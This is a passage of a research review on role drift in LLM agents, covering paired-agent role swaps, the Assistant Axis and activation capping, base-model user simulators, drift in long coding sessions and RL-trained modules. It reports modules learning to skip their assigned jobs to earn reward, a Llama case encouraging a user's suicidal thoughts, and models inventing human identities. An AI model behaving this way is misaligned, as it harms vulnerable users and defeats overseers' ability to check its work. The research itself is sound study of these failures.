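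The 9 per cent figure comes from 24 pairings in which GPT and Claude Sonnet models played the customer. The test excluded Gemini models, including the one that echoed most, because they could not combine tools with this format. Comparing 9 per cent with the average for all models would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

### How models pull on each other

Paired models can also influence each other without swapping roles. In the earlier tests by Li, Liu and colleagues, agents increasingly followed instructions that only their partners had received. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied the direction of this influence in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. An *attractor state* is a stable set of behaviours that conversations settle into regardless of topic.

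The researchers first had each model debate a copy of itself, one for a proposal and one against it. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers, so that replies with similar wording and content lie close together. The debates started from similar points, but each model's final replies ended up in a separate region. The same thing happened when neither copy was assigned a side, so the regions did not come from the assigned roles.

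Ko and Geiping then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner. Suppose that model A ends a debate with its copy at point a, and model B ends one with its own copy at point b. When A debates B, A ends at point m. The pull on A is

pull = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

The dot product counts only movement along the line from a to b. A pull of 0 means that A has not moved along this line, and a pull of 1 means that it has moved as far as b. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints (a pull of 0.665), and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way (0.266).

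Across 17 pairs of models, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model debated itself. The replies also moved far in directions unrelated to the partner's usual endpoint, so the models were not simply averaging their two styles.

Models picked up some of their partners' habits. For example, Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too. Models were less predictable in how they held assigned opinions. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften whichever side they had to defend, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. Grok kept a strongly supportive position throughout.

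Ko and Geiping also describe an earlier finding by Anthropic about conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In more than 90 per cent of them, the discussion moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of what it has just read.

This mutual influence could make echoing more likely, but Ko and Geiping did not measure role swaps. A debater that picks up its opponent's habit of commenting on the debate may still argue for its own side. The results suggest that developers should test the pairs of models they plan to use, since a model that keeps its role with one partner may lose it with another.

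### Why agents swap roles

Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that no person is there to correct the agent. A human hotel clerk would probably be puzzled if a guest offered to help with the booking, but the hotel agent continued as if nothing had happened. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes how such a slip could grow once it is in the history, because both models read it as part of the conversation and may continue in the same way.

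The lack of correction can explain why a role swap continues, but not why it starts. The Salesforce study also had no human sellers for comparison, so it does not show how much a person would help.

The first slip may come from post-training, in which models mostly learn to serve someone else. A customer agent has to receive the kind of help it normally gives, whereas a hotel agent has a familiar job. Customer agents did echo more than sellers in all three kinds of sale. However, the comparison is uneven because Shekkizhar and colleagues used 22 versions of the customer and only three of the seller, and they chose those three partly for their low rates of echoing.

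Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested the effect of training more directly. They took Llama 3 8B as it was before post-training and trained it on 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, but had it learn to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They then tested whether it would keep the role of a user:

1. The user asks a multiple-choice question.
2. The assistant replies that it is unsure and asks the user for the answer.
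3. The model under test writes the user's next message. It fails if it tries to answer the question.

The newly trained model stayed in its role in 94 per cent of 2,000 conversations. The standard assistant version of the same Llama model did so in 63 per cent, although its prompt told it to act as a user. GPT-4o stayed in its role in 39 per cent, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 80 per cent. These failures occurred in the user's second message, so an agent can lose this role even in a short conversation. Naous and colleagues did not give the test to people, and some people might also have guessed an answer.

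Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the same tendency in a model's activations. Their main model, Qwen 3.5 9B, read 720 conversations and wrote about each one from the user's point of view and again from the assistant's. The average difference between its activations in the two cases gives a direction that represents the user's role:

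v = average of [h(user) − h(assistant)]

Here h is the list of activations at the first word of each text. The user direction was only modestly opposed to most of the 20 assistant-like traits the researchers examined, including cooperativeness. During longer simulations, the model's activations moved away from the user direction.

Adding v to the activations made the model's requests shorter and more casual, and made the model more likely to abandon a conversation that was going badly. At the strongest setting, it predicted that the user would leave in 67 per cent of real conversations, up from 48 per cent, but it was no better at predicting when the user would leave. Jeong and colleagues also found that the method exaggerated users' behaviour and could hide differences between users.

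The evidence that training has an effect is therefore strong, but training to be an assistant cannot be the only cause. All the commercial models in the Salesforce study had such training, yet their rates of echoing differed greatly. Li, Hammoud and colleagues also saw swaps in the opposite direction, in which the programmer who was supposed to serve the trader began to give orders.

Another possible cause is that an agent confuses its own messages with its partner's. Chat models learn from conversations in which the person's messages are labelled "user" and the model's are labelled "assistant". When two models talk, each needs a history that labels its own messages "assistant" and its partner's "user". If both receive the same labelled history, the labels must be wrong for at least one of them.

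SPASM, Luo and Laban's system for generating conversations, avoids this by relabeling the conversation history for each agent. It stores every message with its speaker's name. Before an agent replies, SPASM labels that agent's messages SELF and the other agent's messages PARTNER. The words and their order stay the same, and the models need no further training.

Luo and Laban compared this with an ordinary shared history in conversations between a client with a problem and a responder. In one conversation with the ordinary history, a client asked for help with its savings, then in its next message asked whether the responder had thought of making a budget. Later it offered the responder emotional support.

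They tested all nine pairings of GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. With the ordinary history, human reviewers found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the pair. It was most common when GPT-4o mini played the client, at 57 to 82 per cent. With the rewritten history, the reviewers found no echoing. A model judge still flagged 3 to 24 per cent of those conversations, so the claim that rewriting eliminated echoing depends on trusting the human reviewers over the judge. Rewriting the history also reduced drift in most of the clients' answers about their values, feelings and motives, but by less.

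Wrong labels probably do not explain why customer agents echoed in the Salesforce study. The code for its failed reminder looks for an agent's own latest message under the label "assistant", which suggests that each agent already had a history labelled from its own point of view. SPASM's labels may also help because they use SELF instead of "assistant", the name of the role that models learn in post-training. Running the hotel task with SPASM's labels would show how much of the problem comes from the word "assistant".

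## How the model's default assistant character affects a role

A model has had far more training in playing the Assistant, its default character, than in playing any role a developer assigns, so it may drift back towards the Assistant. If so, it should keep a role more easily when the role resembles the Assistant. The simulated patients who cheered up and the hotel guests who began to serve the hotel both fit this idea. But a model can play a patient badly without reverting to the Assistant, so researchers have looked for the Assistant in models' activations.

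Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They built on *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter the user. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more the model tends to show the trait, and adding the direction to the activations strengthens the trait. Lu and colleagues applied this idea to whole characters.

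### A map of 275 roles

The map took five steps:

1. The researchers drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from editor and gamer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
2. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. A model judge rated how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded answers that did not play it at all.
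4. They averaged the activations over all the words of the remaining answers. Fully and partly played answers had separate averages, so one role could produce two. Each model ended up with between 377 and 463 averages.
5. They applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points differs most.

It took 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to capture 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The most important direction was almost the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other.

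The researchers then had each model answer the same questions without a role. This default Assistant was almost at the end of the range on the first direction, beside the consultants, but well inside the range on the next nine. The main difference between a model's characters therefore seems to be how much they resemble the Assistant.

To measure this resemblance directly, Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis*:

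v = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role activations

The second average includes only roles that the model fully played. A reply's position on the axis is its projection, ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's activations. A high value means the model is close to the Assistant, and a low value means it is closer to some other character.

The projection does not show which other character the model is playing. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives harmful answers more often. The directions that distinguish roles account for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Most of the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply.

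The axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues fed the same role-played answers to Gemma's base model, the version before post-training, they found nearly the same directions as in the post-trained version. Some similarity was to be expected, because both versions were given identical text. In a more informative test, the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described therapists, consultants and similar helpers, and less often a religious purpose. This supports the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines a character that the model could already play.

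### Invented lives under steering

*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant in 50 roles that normally lie close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models usually took on these roles but still called themselves language models. For instance, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it.

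With steering, the economist said it had been born in São Paulo. A debugger that had given its name as Qwen now said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Under stronger steering, the debugger called itself C-17 and talked about praying to "the god of the code". Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma preferred non-human ones. Under the strongest steering, both wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

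A researcher may want a simulated citizen to claim a birthplace in São Paulo, but the same claim from an agent that runs a shop would be a memory hallucination. The shop agent Claudius also had a job similar to the Assistant's when it began to claim that it had a human body. A shift along a similar axis could have caused this, but Lu and colleagues did not study Claude, the model behind Claudius.

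### What moves a model along the axis

The models also moved along the axis in conversation, without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each. The models under test had no system prompt, so the only role they could lose was the Assistant.

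Conversations about coding and writing kept all three models within the Assistant's usual range, although *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during much longer coding sessions. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved the models far away from the Assistant. This happened whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

Individual messages had a similar pattern. A model stayed near the Assistant when a user asked for a checklist or a technical explanation, and moved away when a user confided that their hands had been shaking in a pottery class or accused it of hiding behind its training.

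To measure the effect of the latest message, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They used only these numbers to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply.

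These figures suggest that a model's position depends mainly on what the user has just written, and much less on how far it had already moved. This differs from attention decay, in which a system prompt loses influence as the text grows. Under this account, a model could still drift slowly if the user's messages gradually became more personal, but a practical question should then bring it back, even late in the conversation.

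When Qwen played a dishonest financial broker, questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. Qwen returned to the usual range only after several such requests, so the earlier conversation evidently still had some influence.

The low figure for change is weaker evidence against slow accumulation than it may seem. Change is measured between two replies, and the latest message contains little information about the position of the earlier one. A message about shaking hands predicts a reply far from the Assistant, but that reply is a big move only if the previous one was close to the Assistant, as a reply about a spreadsheet would probably be. The conversation so far also influences what the user writes next. A better test would be to send the same message after conversations of different lengths and compare the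 replies.

The experiment also measured how models leave their default character, whereas the earlier tests of role drift measured how they lose an assigned one. An assigned role could still fade as a conversation gets longer, even if the Assistant's position depends mostly on the latest message.

### How much of the Assistant remains in a role

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to the Assistant when a model takes on a role. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the model's activations down into thousands of *features*, most of them inactive at any moment. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a formal tone or the idea of a dog.

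The main model, Google's small Gemma 3 4B, replied to emotional messages as the default Assistant and as four characters: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. It also wrote stories in which characters expressed emotions.

The four assigned characters kept many of the Assistant's features. One feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for every character, including the dog. Another, which makes the model describe itself as an AI, was active in 47 to 99 per cent. The features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories, except for this second one.

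An assigned role therefore seems to be added to the Assistant without replacing it. This could explain why simulated people are often so supportive, and why a model can gradually lose its role and return to the Assistant. However, each role prompt was one short sentence, and a fuller description might suppress more of the Assistant.

The characters also had their own features, such as a childlike tone for Poppy. They shared with the stories what Danilov and colleagues call *Immersive Simulation Mode*, in which the model writes as the character. When the researchers suppressed two features of this mode, the model sounded more like an assistant trying to play someone. One of these features was active in 4 per cent of samples for the default Assistant and in nearly all samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog. It was active in 45 per cent of samples for the teacher, the character most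 similar to the Assistant, which suggests that a role close to the Assistant needs less immersion.

The same feature sometimes became active when the model had no assigned role, most often when the user expressed stress (23 per cent of samples) or anger (16 per cent). Some of these replies included stage directions. In multi-turn conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it gradually. How quickly a model leaves the Assistant character may therefore depend on the model as well as the message.

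Moving a model away from the Assistant does not by itself give it the right character. Jeong and colleagues found a direction for the user's role in Qwen 3.5 9B and tried it on a simulated student in mathematics tutoring. The table compares the simulated student's messages with those of real students.

| Messages that contained | Real students | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
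| Doubt | 34% | 39% | 57% |
| A misunderstanding | 22% | 4% | 19% |
| A mistake | 10% | 13% | 25% |

Steering made misunderstandings about as common as among real students, but it produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes. It also made individual students harder to recognise. When a model judge compared conversations at four steering strengths, it most often ranked the unsteered one as the clearest match for the particular student described in the prompt and the most strongly steered one as the weakest.

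### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant can also damage a model's other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed *activation capping*, which changes the activations only when their projection on the axis falls below a floor, τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to a length of 1. Suppose the projection is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is −3, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3 × v. This adds 3 units along the axis and brings the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, the minimum is 0, and nothing changes. The components of h perpendicular to the axis stay the same in both cases.

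The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama. Capping had to act on several layers at once to have a useful effect, and the best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections from the answers used to build the map, which was roughly the default Assistant's average projection.

Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in tests that assigned the model a persona to elicit them. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50 per cent in its summary. The chosen settings preserved performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores.

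Later work supports the link between the axis and harmful answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tested ordinary steering in nine languages. Harmful assistance fell from 51 to 23 per cent with strong steering towards the Assistant and rose to 58 per cent with steering away from it. With strong enough steering, an axis taken from English reduced harmful assistance about as well as one taken from the conversation's language.

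Capping could be especially useful for companion agents, because emotional conversations cause so much drift. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama recognised the distress and suggested that the user contact other people. The replay does not show how the conversation would have continued, since a real user would have responded to the new replies.

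However, holding a model near the Assistant may make it worse at playing other characters. Anthropic reports that steering towards the Assistant made models more resistant to role-playing prompts. None of the four benchmarks measured how well a capped model keeps an assigned role. In the broker conversation, Qwen still accepted the role under capping, but it refused the unethical requests or offered lawful alternatives. This is good for safety, but it also shows that capping can change how a character behaves.

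Capping probably harms some roles more than others. A programmer or consultant is already close to the Assistant and should lose little. A depressed patient or an angry customer may normally lie below the floor, so capping would push the model towards the Assistant at every word. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which might keep a simulated customer from becoming too much like an assistant. Lu and colleagues mention this version but report no tests of it for role-playing. The student in Jeong and colleagues' study expressed exaggerated doubts, which suggests that each role would need its own limits.

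### Simulated people without assistant training

Another option is to simulate people with a model that has never learned to be the Assistant. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from using assistant-trained models, and that a base model is a better starting point. A base model learns from text by a huge number of writers. Its prediction of the next message can be thought of as an average over the people who might be writing:

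p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c)

Here u is the next message, c is the conversation so far, and the sum runs over possible writers, z. For example, an angry thread about late trains makes an irritable writer more likely. Kang does not claim that the model explicitly calculates this sum. Post-training then shifts the predictions towards one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant, so a role prompt mainly produces an assistant's idea of how a user should behave.

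Kang compared seven pairs of models, each a base model and its assistant-trained version, on five collections of conversations. The base model continued the conversation, while the assistant-trained model was also told to simulate the user. One measure was *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts real messages. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. The table converts Kang's results for two pairs to this scale.

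| Human messages | Mistral Small 24B, base | Mistral Small 24B, assistant | Qwen3 14B, base | Qwen3 14B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit discussions | 10.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 86 |
| Chats with AI models | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Travel planning | 10.9 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 144 |

Both assistant versions predicted people less well, but the difference was modest for Mistral and very large for Qwen, whose post-training included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The kind of post-training therefore seems to matter a lot. Perplexity also favours base models to some extent, because they are trained to predict human text.

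The models' own messages are more direct evidence. In the travel-planning task, each simulated user had a private list of preferences. In one conversation, the travel assistant opened by asking how the user was. The real user and the base model both said they were well and thanked it. The assistant-trained model also said that it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating that were careful about COVID. People expressed 0.9 preferences per message, and base models expressed 0.9 to 1.2. The assistant-trained versions expressed 2.8 to 6.6, so a travel assistant tested on them would rarely have to find out what the user wants.

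Base models also wrote more varied messages than assistant-trained models. Each set of generated messages was scored on how closely it resembled a set of human ones, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and assistant-trained models scored substantially lower.

Kang's evidence that base models better reproduce the order of a conversation is less convincing. In restaurant and travel bookings, Kang compared the models' sequences of three moves, such as requests and answers, with those in real conversations. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, Mistral scored 0.330 before assistant training and 0.346 after it. The assistant version of Qwen2.5 14B did slightly better, at 0.321 against 0.325 for the base version. Only Qwen3 14B became clearly worse, from 0.331 to 0.389.

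A combination of the two kinds of model did best on this test, with a score of 0.280. In this method, which Kang calls *Tandem Modeling*, a base model writes several possible messages and an assistant-trained model chooses one without editing it, so the wording always comes from the base model. The combination's output was nearly as varied as that of the base model alone.

A base model has not learned to follow a system prompt, so Kang instead gives it a role by starting the text with a first-person life story, which the model continues as its author. Base models write these stories by answering open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". Kang then matches the stories to real survey participants by age, income and other characteristics. In three Pew Research Center surveys, this method came closer to the real distribution of answers than earlier ways of assigning personas.

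Naous and colleagues trained models to write users' messages and found further evidence that assistant training interferes with this task. When they started from assistant-trained models, the model with 8 billion parameters predicted users' messages worse than the one with 1 billion (a perplexity of 27.25 versus 18.45), although the larger model would normally be expected to predict text better.

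Yet assistant-trained models can learn some roles well. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a simulated patient much more consistent, starting from a model that was already an assistant. Their score measures agreement with a prompt, whereas Kang mostly measures resemblance to real people, so a simulated patient could do well on one and badly on the other.

Kang's comparison also gave the assistant-trained models only a brief instruction to act as the user, and more detailed prompts might have narrowed the gap. Base models are a less obvious choice for agents that do a job. A shopkeeper agent, for example, must follow its system prompt and use tools reliably, which models learn largely in post-training. Kang acknowledges that base models also have fewer safety constraints and inherit biases from their training text.

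## Role drift in long coding sessions and in teams of agents

A coding agent's role is close to the Assistant, and Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near their default character in short conversations. Real coding sessions can be hundreds of times longer. *ContextEcho*, a benchmark from researchers at Accenture and several other institutions, tests how models behave in the middle of such sessions.

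Twenty-nine volunteers donated 57 sessions with the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. Most were for software projects, and eight were for research or writing. The researchers compared 23 models from ten organisations using one session of 9,643 agent steps, counting each user or agent message as a step. They used all 57 sessions to check whether the results held for other sessions.

### Snapshot-then-probe

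As Li, Liu and colleagues did, the researchers put each probe to a copy, so the session itself stays unchanged:

1. They cut the session's history at a chosen step and copy it.
2. They add a request to set the coding task aside, followed by a probe such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?"
3. They record the model's answer and discard the copy.
4. They repeat the test with a *length-matched filler*, which replaces the history with meaningless placeholder text of the same length and with the same pattern of turns.
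5. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which history came before it. A 3 means that the model answered in the cautious manner of the default Assistant, and a 0 means that it made a plain first-person claim.

The filler shows how the model answers after a long text with no content, so any further change must come from what the session contains. The measure of drift is

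drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, once answered after filler that it had no personal preferences in the way humans do, then described Python's practical strengths. This scored 3. Halfway through the real session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0. The gap between these two answers is 3. The main results average five probes about coding at 12 points in the session. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

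Having a favourite language does no harm in itself. The researchers use "drift" to mean a change in how the model talks, and do not assume that it has a lasting identity. Models kept the basic facts about themselves. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", compared with 0.63 on questions such as "Are we friends?" On factual questions, such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested.

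### How many models drift, and how soon

Of the 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. Neither the company that made a model nor its training in reasoning predicted the size of the gap. The table shows four examples.

| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
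| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The researchers call Opus 4.1 an unexplained exception in a family of models that otherwise drifts. In the table, Opus 4.1 already scored below 1 after meaningless filler, so it may simply have had little of the Assistant's caution to lose. A small gap can mean that a model kept the Assistant's manner, as Llama 3.3 70B did (2.62 and 2.65), or that it showed little of that manner in this test to begin with.

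Newer models vary even more. In tests on ten sessions, the gap was 0.01 for GPT-6, 0.04 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study.

The drift appears early in a session rather than building up over thousands of steps. At the start of the long session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step. Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the gap was present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Attention decay would instead produce little drift at first and more as the text grew.

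Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. The 57 sessions contained 169 compactions, and the average gap changed by only −0.03 after compaction. In the long session, the gap increased about as often as it decreased, but the researchers measured it 100 steps after each compaction. Some models drift within 25 steps, so they could have returned briefly to their usual manner and drifted again before the measurement.

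### What the drift gap measures

An agent's own history matters little. Replacing it with a shuffled version or another agent's session changed the gap by less than 0.02. Reading real agent work of any kind seems to be enough to change how a model talks about itself, which would also explain why the change comes so early.

In the comparison of 23 models, the long session came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so nearly every other model had to continue a conversation in which another model had written "its" replies. Some of the drift may therefore be imitation, much as models in debates pick up their partners' habits. In the full collection, histories from Claude Code caused about twice as much drift in the same model as histories from Codex. The researchers have not tested all 23 models on sessions that the models produced themselves.

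The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5 rescored 190 of the answers, and its scores exactly matched Sonnet 4.6's on 61 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. Both judges' scores gave the same average gap, 0.32, so many of their disagreements cancelled out.

Across the full collection, five judges put Sonnet 5's average gap anywhere between −0.12 and +0.17, so they disagreed on whether the model had drifted at all. They agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. An open model, Qwen3 32B, drifted in all 57 sessions, with an average gap of 0.47. Answer length and counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference, which need no judge, also distinguished the two kinds of answer. Large gaps are therefore credible, but a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 could come from the choice of judge.

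When the researchers steered Qwen3 32B back towards the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis, its activations returned to the usual range, but its answers scored slightly lower than before. A monitor that measured only this axis could therefore report a recovery that users would not notice in the answers.

### The anchor exchange

To reverse the drift, the researchers insert a short *anchor* of about 78 tokens between the history and the probe. It consists of two user messages, each with a scripted reply:

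- The identity message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user.
- The format message asks for a terminal command on a single line without any explanation, and gives an example.

With the anchor, nearly all models scored close to 3. To find out why, the researchers also tried placebos, which were exchanges of the same form on unrelated topics, such as converting two kilometres to metres. The table shows Sonnet 5's average scores in ten sessions.

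| Text inserted | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions, stated twice without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the anchor's improvement. Any brief, disciplined exchange seems to make the model drop the manner it had adopted during the session. The rest of the improvement depends on the anchor's content, which comes close to giving away the answers. For example, a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably not name the kind of code it finds most beautiful.

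The anchor does more than undo the drift. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the real session and 3.00 with the anchor, so it was far more cautious with the anchor than after filler. The anchor also raised scores in models that had hardly drifted, so the researchers describe it as a general reset.

Sonnet 5 still scored near the maximum about 100 messages after a single anchor, whereas the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. The same content also worked better in user messages than in the system prompt (3.00 versus 2.57 for Sonnet 4.5). This fits earlier evidence that recent messages can outweigh text at the top of the context window.

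### Better tool calls, worse formatting

In one practical test, models had to output a single terminal command with no introduction or formatting, in a chat without tools. Four Claude models broke this rule 18 to 53 percentage points more often with the real history than with filler. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, although several wrote far longer replies. When the instructions specified the exact output, such as a one-word answer, the history made no difference in Sonnet 4.6, the model tested.

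Opus 4.1 had almost no drift gap, yet after a real session it broke the format rule more often and wrote 7 to 10 times as much. The same history can evidently disrupt formatting without changing how a model talks about itself, so persona drift may not be the cause of the formatting failures.

Improving formatting does not depend on persona either. After a real session, Sonnet 5 followed four other formats, including a small table and a data file, in 82.1 per cent of trials. This rose to 90.2 per cent with the anchor and 89.4 per cent with the unit-conversion placebo.

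With tools, the real history helped the models. The researchers stopped the long session at 25 points and had three models predict the agent's next tool call. Details such as file names matched the original better, by 0.15 to 0.22 on average, after the real history than after an equally long history of another task. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the recent work belonged to the same task and 0.02 when it did not. The gains probably came from file paths and error messages in the history rather than from drift making the models better programmers.

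These averages exclude cases in which a model produced no valid tool call. When the researchers counted those cases as zero, the gain remained positive for all three models but was statistically significant only for Kimi K2.6. Still, clearing the history to restore an agent's manner could discard information the agent needs for its work, and a short reminder avoids that risk.

### Modules that do each other's work

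In a team, whether an agent does its own part of the work matters more than its manner. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, studied systems of several *modules*, language models that each have one job and pass their results on. They trained the modules with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only when the system's final answer was correct. Accuracy rose, but the modules increasingly stopped doing their assigned jobs.

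One system answered yes-or-no questions using Wikipedia. A module wrote a search query, a search engine fetched passages, and a second module, the Reader, had to answer from those passages or say that they did not settle the question. The researchers tested the Reader by changing the passages. When the question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, they replaced the passage that places Mount Diablo in California with one that places it in Nevada. A Reader answering only from the passages should now answer no.

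Before reinforcement learning, the Reader gave the answer that fitted the altered passage 86 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it did so 54 per cent of the time, slightly above the 51 per cent expected if it ignored the passages. The search engine sometimes fetched the wrong passage, so answering from memory often earned the reward more reliably.

The other system answered multi-step questions. A Decomposer with 7 billion parameters broke each question into simpler ones, and a Solver with 0.5 billion answered them in order. The Decomposer could read the source passages but had to leave the answers to the Solver. For a question about the county that contains Imperial, Texas, it should have first asked which county that was, then referred to the answer as "#1". Instead it wrote "Pecos County, Texas" into the later questions, so the Solver no longer had to find it.

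The share of sub-questions that gave away an answer rose from 14 to 60 per cent. It tripled in a single round after the fourth round of training, as if the Decomposer had learned a shortcut.

Role drift can cause problems even when the user has seen only correct answers. A Reader that relies on memory will keep giving old answers after someone updates the documents. If the Decomposer has already solved the problem, nobody can check the steps separately or save money by giving them to a cheaper model.

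### The Role Anchor penalty

The remedy that Cao and colleagues propose, *Role Anchor*, is a penalty during training and has nothing to do with the anchor exchange in coding sessions. It compares a module's predictions under its role prompt with its predictions under a neutral prompt that leaves out the role's restrictions. For each possible next token v, the effect of the role is

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

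A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. The method subtracts the average of u over the module's five most likely tokens, because adding the same amount to every token's value would leave the module's choices unchanged. With ū for the adjusted value, the penalty is

L = average of [ū(v) now − ū(v) before reinforcement learning]²

Training then maximises the reward minus λ × L, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

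Suppose there are only two likely tokens, "#1" and "Nepal". Switching from the neutral prompt to the role prompt doubles the probability of "#1" from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves that of "Nepal" from 0.4 to 0.2. So u is 0.69 for "#1" and −0.69 for "Nepal", with an average of zero. If training removes the role prompt's effect on the module, both values become 0 and the penalty is 0.69², or about 0.48.

The table compares averages over three runs for the two kinds of training at the same late stage. At that stage, the Reader without the penalty followed altered passages slightly more often than the 54 per cent given above.

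| Module and measure | Reward only | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: correct final answers | 45% | 38% |
| Reader: follows altered passage | 59% | 87% |
| Reader: correct despite an irrelevant passage | 19% | 3% |
| Decomposer: correct final answers | 55% | 30% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions that give away an answer | 60% | 14% |

The Reader kept its role with a modest loss of accuracy. In a comparison of penalty strengths, however, the weakest penalty raised accuracy from 34 to 41 per cent and the share of answers that followed the altered passage from 75 to 90 per cent.

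For the Decomposer, the penalty removed an average of 86 per cent of the accuracy gained in training. Cao and colleagues conclude that most of that gain came from doing the Solver's job, which is plausible because the small Solver could answer few questions on its own. But a strong penalty may also block useful learning, so the 86 per cent may overstate how much of the gain came from drift. With Role Anchor, successive updates to the Decomposer pointed in almost unrelated directions, which could mean either that it had nothing legitimate left to learn or that the penalty prevented it from learning.

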